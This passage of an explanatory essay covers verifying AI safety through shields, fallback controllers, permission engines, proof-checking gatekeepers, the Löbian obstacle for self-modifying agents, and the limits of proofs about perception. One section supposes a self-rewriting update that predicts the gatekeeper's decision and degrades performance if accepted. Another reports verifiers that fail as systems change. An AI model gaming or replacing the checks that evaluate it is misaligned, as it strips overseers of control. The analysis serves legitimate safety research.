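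For the cart, proving each action separately seems a poor choice, because a language model may need longer than the 0.1 s between decisions to write a proof. The proof obligation also has nearly the same form every time, so it makes more sense to prove once that the guard is sufficient and then only test the guard at each decision. A new proof for each action is more useful when an agent makes fewer decisions and nobody can anticipate its actions.

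### Shields

Several other methods enforce a specification without requiring proofs from the agent. Engineers use permission rules and fallback controllers in working systems, and researchers have tested shields in experiments with learning agents.

A *shield* is a component that designers compute in advance from the specification to block unsafe actions. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent has to try actions before it knows how good they are, so it can cause harm while learning, which a shield prevents from the first attempt.

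Designers can compute a shield by solving the same kind of game that produced the table of speeds and gaps for the cart. In that table, a cart moving at 2 squares per turn needs a gap of at least 2 squares, and one moving at 3 needs a gap of at least 4.

Suppose the cart is moving at speed 2 and is 5 squares from a box. If it accelerates, it will be at speed 3 with a gap of 2, which is not in the table. If it keeps its speed, the gap will be 3, and if it brakes, it will be at speed 1 with a gap of 4. Both are in the table. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways the shield can use this information. It can give the agent a list of all the safe actions, here "keep speed" and "brake", before the agent chooses. Or it can let the agent choose freely and replace the action only if it could lead to a violation.

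The table already accounts for later turns. If the cart accelerates with 5 squares left, it doesn't hit the box on that turn, but it can't avoid hitting it later. A filter that checked only the next turn would allow this.

At run time, the shield only has to look up an answer. It also doesn't depend on how the agent works, so designers can replace a small agent with a huge neural network and keep the shield. The difficulty comes earlier, because designers need a finite model of the environment that is simple enough for the algorithm to solve. The model can ignore anything that doesn't affect safety, such as what is in the cart's boxes, but the number of states still grows quickly as designers add details. An Airlock never has to solve the whole game, because it needs proofs only for the calls an agent requests. Its clauses can also be so complex that no algorithm could decide every case.

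### Fallback controllers

A *fallback controller* is a simple controller that takes over when a more complex one might cause trouble. The complex controller may perform far better, but designers only have to prove that the simple one is safe and that it always takes over early enough. Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

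In the cart, braking is the fallback for the route planner. The Airlock's control step provides a similar fallback between the agent's calls. It waits if waiting is safe, repairs the situation if it can, and otherwise ends the contract. But a travel agent is harder to stop safely than a cart. A parked cart is never at fault under passive safety, while a half-booked trip may include a room that nobody can cancel. Designers therefore also have to prove that ending the contract does not violate its clauses.

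### Permission rules

A *permission engine* checks each request against rules that people have written, such as which accounts may open a file. This is the most familiar method of the group. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss several recent versions for AI agents, including FORGE, which can apply rules that refer to the agent's earlier actions, and CaMeL, which separates an agent's planning from untrusted data and restricts what its tools can do.

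A permission engine can enforce its rules even against a malicious agent, but someone still has to show that obeying the rules prevents the harm. Suppose the family's rule is that no booking may cost more than 700 euros. The agent could obey it and still exceed the budget by booking three nights at 700 euros each, or 2,100 in total. The rule would also block two bookings of 900 and 1,000 euros, although together they are within the budget.

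A better rule is to allow a booking only if its cap plus the committed total is at most 2,000 euros. This gives the same answers as the proof requirement did in the travel example, and a computer can apply it instantly. So for a simple budget, demanding proofs adds little. Proofs help more when clauses interact, when the agent can't see the whole state, or when deciding whether an action is safe requires real reasoning.

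A rule that provably prevents the harm, like the cart's guard, is probably the best option when designers can find one, because the agent never has to prove anything.

### Cryptographic certificates

The Airlock needs access to the facts that a proof is about, but sometimes whoever checks an action shouldn't see them. For example, a hotel might want evidence that a payment is within the family's budget, while the family wants to keep the budget private. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to an agent's action. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation, and the proof can hide the private data.

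The first step is to turn the policy into arithmetic. In Gabbay's translation, a condition becomes an expression that equals 0 if the condition is true and is positive if it is false:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their two expressions, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A condition such as "x is less than y" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

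Suppose the agent must send a document to the consulate, which has the number 7, and must report a new total t equal to the old 900 euros plus the booking of 1,000. If r is the number of the recipient, the policy becomes

(r − 7)² + (t − 1,900)² = 0.

With r = 7 and t = 1,900, the left-hand side is 0, so the action complies. If the agent reported a total of 1,800, the left-hand side would be 10,000. For the compliant action, a cryptographic proof system then produces a short certificate that the expression equals 0, which doesn't have to reveal r or t.

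The translation can also handle computations with many steps. Gabbay's example calculates powers using a table in which each result points to the earlier result it depends on. The entry for 2² = 4 points to 2¹ = 2, which points to 2⁰ = 1. If a step is missing, the table fails the check even if every result in it is correct.

Such a certificate shows that particular data satisfy the policy, whereas the Airlock's proofs cover every outcome that a tool model allows, including outcomes that depend on what other people do next. Designers would have to reduce the Airlock's guarantee to a finite check before a cryptographic certificate could provide it. The cryptographic guarantee would also rely on forgery being too hard to compute, not on forgery being impossible. Gabbay's paper is a proposal that leaves open how to write and audit the policies and how to run the system in practice.

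Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, use the word "proof" differently, to mean a signed record of what an agent did. Software allows or refuses each action under a contract, and a separate component records the decision and its effects. A validator then checks, among other things, that every action had permission, that refused actions had no effects, and that nobody has altered the record. If the checks pass, it issues a certificate, which the system can require before the agent's next action.

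Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, have tested a preliminary version on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% overhead to a batch of simultaneous tasks. The validator also rejected the altered records they tested. Their system has been tested more than Gabbay's, but it certifies something weaker. If the rules allowed the cart to accelerate and it then hit someone, the record could still pass every check.

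## Systems that must prove their own changes safe

A gatekeeper that requires a proof before a program runs can also control updates. Suppose the cart's software rewrites itself every night to deliver boxes faster. The gatekeeper could require a proof about each new version, just as it does for the contractor's program. This gets harder if the new version will write further versions, and harder still if the gatekeeper is part of the software that changes.

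### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, as the cart's ordinary controller does. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for improvements, using axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
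- the program's own initial code, including the proof searcher
- the environment, including which inputs can follow which outputs, and how probably
- rewards and costs, such as the penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle
- the *utility*, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The list also includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The program can contain a description of itself without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing its own code.

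The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. As in LCF, they can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, so they can't insert a false step. They can also propose a rewrite. The machine carries it out only after proving a *target theorem* of the form

u(switch at time t) > u(keep searching at time t),

where u is the utility. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The rewrite may then replace everything, including the searcher.

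Schmidhuber proves that such a change is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the target theorem accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so proving the theorem shows that waiting for one isn't worth it. This result depends on the axioms being consistent, and it doesn't rule out a much better program that the searcher would need a century to find, or whose benefits can't be proved.

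A useful rewrite can still be unsafe. Suppose the cart earns 1 point for each box and loses a million points if it hits someone. A rewrite that delivers 100 more boxes a day but adds 0.00005 to the daily chance of a collision gains 100 points a day and loses 50 on average. The target theorem is therefore true, and the machine switches. Designers who want a strict safety property have to write it into the utility or change the target theorem. The machine could later change its utility too, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

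### Why nobody built a full version

The searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to their initial probabilities. A program of 20 instructions, each picked from 10 possibilities, might get a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search can take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is as fast as the best proof-writing program up to a constant factor, but in this example that factor is 10²⁰. The machine may speed up its own searcher only after finding a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

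Language models can now find many proofs far more quickly, but a proof still needs axioms from which the claim follows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that considers adding a tool for running tests. The tool may help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained and what tasks it gets, and nobody has axioms that settle which will happen.

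*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the environment rest on arbitrary assumptions about probabilities, which makes them no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is fair for claims about future rewards, but less convincing for a claim such as "the new subroutine returns the same answers as the old one", which depends only on the code and the hardware.

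### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) describes a problem that even a machine with unlimited time faces when its successor will make its own decisions. A "tiling" agent approves successors built on the same principles as itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

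The problem comes from two theorems about any proof system T that has checkable rules and includes ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ P means "T proves P", and T ⊬ P means "T does not prove P". T can express statements about its own proofs, and the formula Prov(P) means "T has a proof of P".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬Prov(0 = 1).

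Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is that if T proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then T proves P itself:

if T ⊢ Prov(P) → P, then T ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P but does not prove P.
2. Add ¬P to T as an axiom. The new system is consistent, because T could not prove P.
3. The new system proves ¬Prov(P), from ¬P and line 1.
4. But "T does not prove P" amounts to "adding ¬P to T causes no contradiction". The new system has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

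*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove the statement P.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose version 1 of the cart's software may take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It evaluates whether to install version 2, which plans better but follows the same rule. Version 1 can't list everything version 2 will do, since version 2 will find manoeuvres that version 1 would never find. Version 1 therefore needs a general argument. The obvious one uses Safe(a) to mean "action a meets the specification".

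1. Version 2 takes an action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a) in T.
2. So if version 2 takes action a, then Prov(Safe(a)).
3. Whatever T proves is true, so Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a).
4. So every action that version 2 takes is safe.

Version 1 has to prove all of this in T. It can prove lines 1 and 2 by analysing version 2's code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 only for actions that it can already prove safe. If T proved line 3 for every action, it would also prove that accelerating towards a person one metre away is safe. T can prove that this is not safe, so T would be inconsistent.

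Version 1 must therefore reject version 2, although version 2 is just as careful. The people who chose T presumably believe line 3, but their belief isn't a proof in T.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that the designers can't solve the problem just by telling version 1 to treat "a proof exists" as being as good as a proof. Version 1 might prove "either this action is safe, or T proves that it is safe" without proving either half. A proof of either half would permit the action, but the rule doesn't cover a proof of the combined statement. Extending T so that it can always go from "P is provable" to P doesn't work either, because Löb's theorem then applies to the extended system.

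The obstacle also matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that the machine is protected against destructive later rewrites because it must prove the first rewrite useful with all its later effects included. But Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way to construct that proof. Some rewrites may avoid this problem because the target theorem only compares two futures. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and changes nothing else, the machine may be able to prove that the faster future is better without proving that either one is good.

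### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution is to give each version a proof system that can prove less than the previous version's. If T₀ is the weakest system, T₁ is T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P is true". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If version 1 uses T₁₀ and version 2 uses T₉, version 1 can prove line 3, because T₁₀ includes the axioms that whatever T₉ proves is true. But after ten changes the software is down to T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument. A cart that updates itself every night for a year would have to start at T₃₆₅.

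Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric construction avoids this decline. In outline, every version uses the same system T, which contains a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number that the axioms leave open. T has extra axioms of the form:

if κ > 0 and T proves P, then P is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Before installing a version, the software must prove that this version and its successors will be safe for κ versions in all. Version 1 can now argue as follows:

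1. Version 2's own driving is safe (from its code).
2. Version 2 installs version 3 only with a proof in T that the κ versions starting with version 3 are safe.
3. By the extra axioms, at least the κ − 1 versions starting with version 3 are safe.
4. Together with version 2, that makes κ safe versions.

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Version 2 can use the same argument about version 3, so the chain never has to stop. People can show by induction that the extra axioms are true for κ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and conclude that every version is safe. T can't prove this itself. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because that would let it prove its own consistency.

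This approach only works for requirements that can be split into stages, such as "no collision." It doesn't work for "the box eventually arrives," because each version of the system could leave the delivery to the next.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign almost correct probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.89 and 0.91, it can be certain that the probability is in that range, but in general it can't be certain of the exact value. The proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and no program can compute them all. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their own results to uncertain environments only crudely and left the general problem open.

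Later proposals make other compromises. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own beliefs, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a program that estimates whether statements are true, instead of proving them, might be able to trust itself, although it may have to withdraw an estimate when a new argument appears. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers only approximate trust in successors over a limited period. None of these would let the cart prove that all its future versions are safe.

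### A checker that the system cannot change

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by preventing the software from changing the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper uses a small independent checker and never has to prove that T is sound, because people have already decided to rely on T. If every version must submit each action to the same gatekeeper, version 1 doesn't need to prove that version 2 is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem about the travel agent takes this approach. It covers any sequence of requests, so it still holds if the agent rewrites itself between two of them.

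A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and let the AI beneath it become very powerful, which might make it easier to prove that the AI has desirable properties. A fixed meta level seems the better choice for any system that engineers might build soon, since few applications require software to replace the component that evaluates it.

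Löb's theorem applies again if the cart's software proposes a new gatekeeper that uses the same system T, because the old gatekeeper can't prove in T that everything the new one accepts is true. People can approve the change by reading the new gatekeeper, but if they accept it because the old one did, they are relying on a proof that Löb's theorem rules out. If the software replaces the specification, people have to judge the new specification too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints verified for one generator or evaluator may fail after a revision.

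A fixed gatekeeper also has to turn down some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an update whose effect depends on the gatekeeper's decision. For example, an update could work out whether the gatekeeper will accept it, then make the cart worse if so and better if not. Either decision would be a mistake. The paper proves that no gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else, and that allowing random choices with a bounded error rate doesn't help. With a limit on running time and a known, finite list of proposals, the gatekeeper can try them all, but the result then applies only to performance within that limit.

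### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed mostly dropped the proof requirement. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine around a coding agent that edits its own code while its language model stays fixed. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and programs it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

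After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The system also outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes and another without an archive. Nobody had to prove that any of the changes, such as better editing tools, would help. But the results cover only the tasks the agents tried, whereas a Gödel machine's proof would cover everything its axioms allow, including later rewrites.

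Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system, which Schmidhuber helped design, therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

Repeated testing also lets errors accumulate. If a test wrongly accepts one harmful change in a thousand, the chance that it accepts at least one out of a thousand independent harmful changes is 63%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total risk across the whole sequence of changes. If the total allowed risk is 5%, designers might allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Later changes need stronger evidence, so the system tests for longer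 or misses more improvements. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, in some settings, no test that sorts changes into safe and unsafe can both control the total risk and keep letting useful changes through.

The test itself can stop working as the system changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that a saved verifier in the SEAR system was wrong about 91% of the later trial runs it passed. The survey recommends that no component that can change should both propose a change and judge it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection procedure is fixed, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the changes.

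Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments under human supervision, where a bad version could do little more than fail its tests. By contrast, a cart has to test new software on a real floor. If a trial version hits a worker, engineers can restore the old software but can't undo the injury, so *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls for setting limits on trials before they begin.

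## Where perception breaks the chain of proof

The proofs about the cart concern d, the true distance to the nearest person, but the controller has to apply its guard to an estimate of d that software makes from a camera image.

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s and a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. As worked out earlier, the guard allows the cart to accelerate only if the gap is more than 1.694 m. The true gap is 1.5 m, but the camera software reports 1.8 m, so the controller accelerates the cart.

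A tenth of a second later, the cart is moving at 2.1 m/s and the gap is 1.145 m. The cart needs 1.339 m to stop before the person reaches it. It brakes at this decision but hits the person about 0.4 s later at roughly 0.45 m/s. If it had braked one decision earlier, it would have needed only 1.25 m and could have stopped in time.

Every step of the proof is correct. It shows that accelerating is safe if the actual gap, d, is more than 1.694 m, but d was 1.5 m. The controller tested whether the *reported* gap, rather than d, was more than 1.694 m.

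### When an error bound helps

Let m be the reported gap in metres, and suppose we have a proof that m never exceeds d by more than 0.3. The designers can then raise the guard to 1.694 + 0.3 = 1.994 metres. If m > 1.994, then d ≥ m − 0.3 > 1.694, and the old proof applies. With a reported gap of 1.8 metres, the cart now brakes. Underestimating the gap can only make the cart brake when it doesn't need to.

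The same method deals with delay. If the software takes 0.1 s to process an image, a cart moving steadily at 2 m/s and a person walking towards it get 0.35 m closer in that time, so the guard rises to 2.344 m. Each correction makes the cart more cautious, but the proof still holds.

Suppose the software mistakes a crouching worker 1.5 m away for a box. It reports the distance to the next person it finds, who is 20 m away, an error of 18.5 m. If it finds nobody else, it has no distance to report, and no margin on the guard is large enough. The designers need a different kind of claim, such as "whenever a person is within 1.7 m, the software detects that person". To prove this, they would have to describe mathematically what people look like to a camera.

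### Why "pedestrian" has no formula

A specification for the detector might begin by requiring that, for every image x, if x shows a person, the detector outputs "person". To a computer, a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, so the designers need a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a person. A rule such as "a tall shape with a round top" would miss a crouching worker and anyone carrying a large box, and it would include some lamps.

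If somebody found a correct formula for detecting people that a computer could evaluate quickly, the cart could evaluate it on each image and wouldn't need a neural network. Engineers train networks because nobody knows such a formula. Sorting is different because someone can easily define a sorted list without knowing how to sort one.

Under a definition by cause, which looks more promising, an image shows a person if light from a person reached the camera. But a proof that uses this definition needs a model of all the images that people can cause, in any clothing, posture and light. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is no established method for modelling the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

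Some images also lack the information a detector needs. A stack of boxes produces the same pixels whether it hides a worker or empty floor, so no detector can distinguish the two. The designers have to either assume that someone could step out from behind any stack, or exempt the cart from the specification when someone does.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, count tasks that are hard to formalise among the main obstacles to verifying AI systems, and advise starting with a specification for the whole system. For the cart, that is "if v ≠ 0, then d > 0", which doesn't mention pixels. This is good advice, but it moves the problem into the environment model, which must include an assumption that connects images to people before the designers can prove the formula for a cart that steers by camera.

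### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system reported no sensor failures. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away.

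| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the neighbouring lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
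| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 42 m within the braking limits Uber had set. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 m left. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

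The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Nobody had proved this software correct, but the case shows how little a proof about its route planning might have achieved. The theorem "if every object follows its predicted path, the car hits nothing" could have been true that night even though the car hit Herzberg, because she did not follow her predicted path.

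Writing an environment model might still have helped. The rule about crosswalks would have had to appear as an explicit assumption, and a reviewer could have objected to it. Mitsch and colleagues' model avoids such rules by letting any obstacle, whatever its label, move in any direction up to a top speed. That is practical for a slow robot but would restrict a car much more. A car at 45 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² takes almost three seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk 4.3 m in that time. The car would have to slow down for anyone standing within 4.3 m of its path, including many people on the pavement.

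When Uber's system was driving, it switched off the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's maker. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded. In 17 of 20 variations the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is little evidence of whether real ones would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in the dark. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but by then Uber knew exactly which encounter the software had to handle.

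### Proofs about neural networks

The network inside a detector is a mathematical function, so it is possible to prove things about it. Many networks consist mostly of weighted sums followed by a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Here is a very small network that turns a gap d, between 0 and 10 m, into a speed for the cart:

h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 3)

speed = h₁ − h₂

To prove that the speed never exceeds 2 m/s, we can consider whether each ReLU is off (its output is 0) or on.

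- If both are off, the speed is 0.
- If only the first is on, d is at most 3, so the speed d − 1 is at most 2.
- If both are on, the speed is (d − 1) − (d − 3) = 2.
- The second can't be on alone, because d would have to be below 1 and above 3.

With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is a number with 91 digits.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that avoids most of these cases. It looks for an input that violates the property, and at first it lets its candidate solution break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often only about a tenth of the ReLUs needed to be split.

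The researchers tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu's developers had replaced a table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. An earlier version had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but there are infinitely many inputs between any two tested ones. With Reluplex, the researchers could prove properties for whole ranges of inputs, for example that the networks give no unnecessary advice to turn.

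Such specifications were possible because the inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Other equipment had already done the perception. In the cart, a network of this kind would correspond to the controller, not the camera software.

Many newer tools calculate bounds instead of starting with individual cases. In the small network above, h₁ lies between 0 and 9 and h₂ between 0 and 7, so the speed must lie between −7 and 9. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the tool splits the range of gaps at 3 m. Below 3 m, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. Above 3 m, both ReLUs are on and the speed is exactly 2. This method, called *branch and bound*, suits graphics processors because they can work on many pieces of the range at once.

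An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress in verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, although some of these problems had originally taken days. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers had built with Claude Code in two months, decided 3,108 problems.

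These tools usually give an answer without a proof that a separate checker could test. In the competition's main track, they returned 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 955 of them from one early-stage tool with a last-minute bug. Rounding errors are another problem. *Reluplex* acknowledged that its arithmetic did not guarantee soundness, and counterexamples that depend on the last few digits still cause trouble in the competition. Ladner and colleagues name proofs from every tool as a long-term goal.

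### Robust but wrong

Most of the competition's image problems concern *robustness*. A network is robust at an image x₀ with a known label if it gives that same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. A verifier can test this without a formula for "person", because a human has already labelled x₀.

The permitted changes are usually tiny:

| Task | What may change | Parameters in the network |
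|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects indoors | The camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees | Up to 7.4 million |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | Each colour value, by 1/255 of its range | Up to 76,000 |
| Classifying larger photographs with VGGNet-16 | Between one pixel and all of them | 138 million |

The cart travels 0.2 m between two decisions, 20,000 times as far as the camera moves in the first task. A worker who puts on a dark jacket changes thousands of pixels by much more than 1/255. So a proof of robustness at one image applies to almost none of the images the cart will see next.

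A robust answer can also be wrong. A detector that outputs "empty aisle" for every image is perfectly robust but would never trigger a stop for a person. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. If such a network mislabels an image, a proof of robustness shows that it will make the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

Training for robustness can help, but the results are far below what a cart needs. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255, classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly and was provably correct throughout the permitted range for 66%. For a network trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

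Robustness is worth proving where small disturbances are a real danger, such as sensor noise or an attacker who alters pixels, but a proof of robustness doesn't establish that the detector finds people.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Another approach gives the verifier a mathematical model of the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. They trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce a plausible camera image for each position of the aircraft. Then they connected the two:

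position → generator → image → controller → steering → new position

The combined network takes a few numbers as input instead of an image. In a version that Ladner and colleagues describe, there are four: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. With so few inputs, existing tools can follow the aircraft from a range of starting positions and prove that it stays within safe limits.

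The cart's designers could train a generator too. It would take the gap and a few numbers for lighting and posture, and produce an image of a person at that distance. A verifier could then check whether the camera software ever overestimates the gap by more than 0.3 m. VNN-COMP included a similar task, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance and another network estimates the distance from the image. Of 21 properties, the two best tools proved 8 and refuted 12. The method can therefore find real faults in an estimator, at least for images up to 64 by 64 pixels.

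But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Nobody has shown that a generator produces every image a real camera could, and two numbers for the appearance of a scene can hardly cover rain, glare, skid marks and a dirty lens. A trained generator probably leaves out the rarest images, because its training data contained few of them, so it is unlikely to be an overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of black-box simulator at level 1 of their scale.

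### Contracts on perception error

Designers can also leave the images out of the proof. In a *perception contract*, they assume a limit on the camera software's error and prove that the whole system is safe if the error stays within that limit. The cart's bound of 0.3 m is a simple example. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes several such methods.

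Working backwards from the proof shows how much error the cart can tolerate, which can vary with distance. An error of 2 m is harmless if the person is 10 m away. The contract could therefore require that the software never overestimates the gap by more than 20%. The guard then becomes 1.2 × 1.694 = 2.033 m, and the requirement is easier for the camera software to meet at long range.

This division gives the people who build the detector a number to meet, and they don't need to understand the proof. But the proof still assumes that the software meets the contract, and someone has to check whether it does.

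Engineers often model a detector's mistakes with a table of errors called a *confusion matrix*. If the detector reports "clear" for 10 out of 1,000 images that show a person, they put a 1% chance of a miss into the model. If the model also assumes that misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in five images in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But a detector that mistakes a crouching worker for a box will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, when the image has barely changed. The Uber software failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian for more than five seconds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* makes the related argument that simple error probabilities and noise parameters can't describe real vision systems well enough.

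If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But anything that hides a worker from the camera, such as a shelf, is likely to hide him from the lidar too.

### Statistical bounds and their assumptions

*Conformal prediction* is a method that turns test results into an error bound with a known probability. Suppose the engineers collect 999 images and measure the true gap for each with a tape or a laser. They then calculate how much the software overestimated each gap. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 0.3 m, the chance that the software overestimates the gap in the next image by more than 0.3 m is at most 1%.

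This is a theorem, and it holds for any detector, however badly designed. It requires only that the next image comes from the same source as the 999, meaning that all 1,000 images were equally likely to arrive in any order.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines such bounds with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. For each image, the perception software returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the reported gap is 1.8 m and the bound is 0.3 m, the true gap could be as small as 1.5 m, so the shield prevents the cart from accelerating. The paper criticises an earlier method, which replaced the camera with a simple approximation, for relying on measured precision without such a guarantee.

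A 1% error rate is too high for the cart. It processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the error could exceed the bound 360 times an hour on average. Most of these errors would be harmless because nobody would be close to the limit. But if the designers want less than a one in a thousand chance of even one such error in an hour, and they add up the risks of the individual images, the risk per image must be below one in 36 million. Conformal prediction then needs about 36 million test images. Collecting them would take 1,000 hours of driving, and successive images would still be too similar to count as separate tests.

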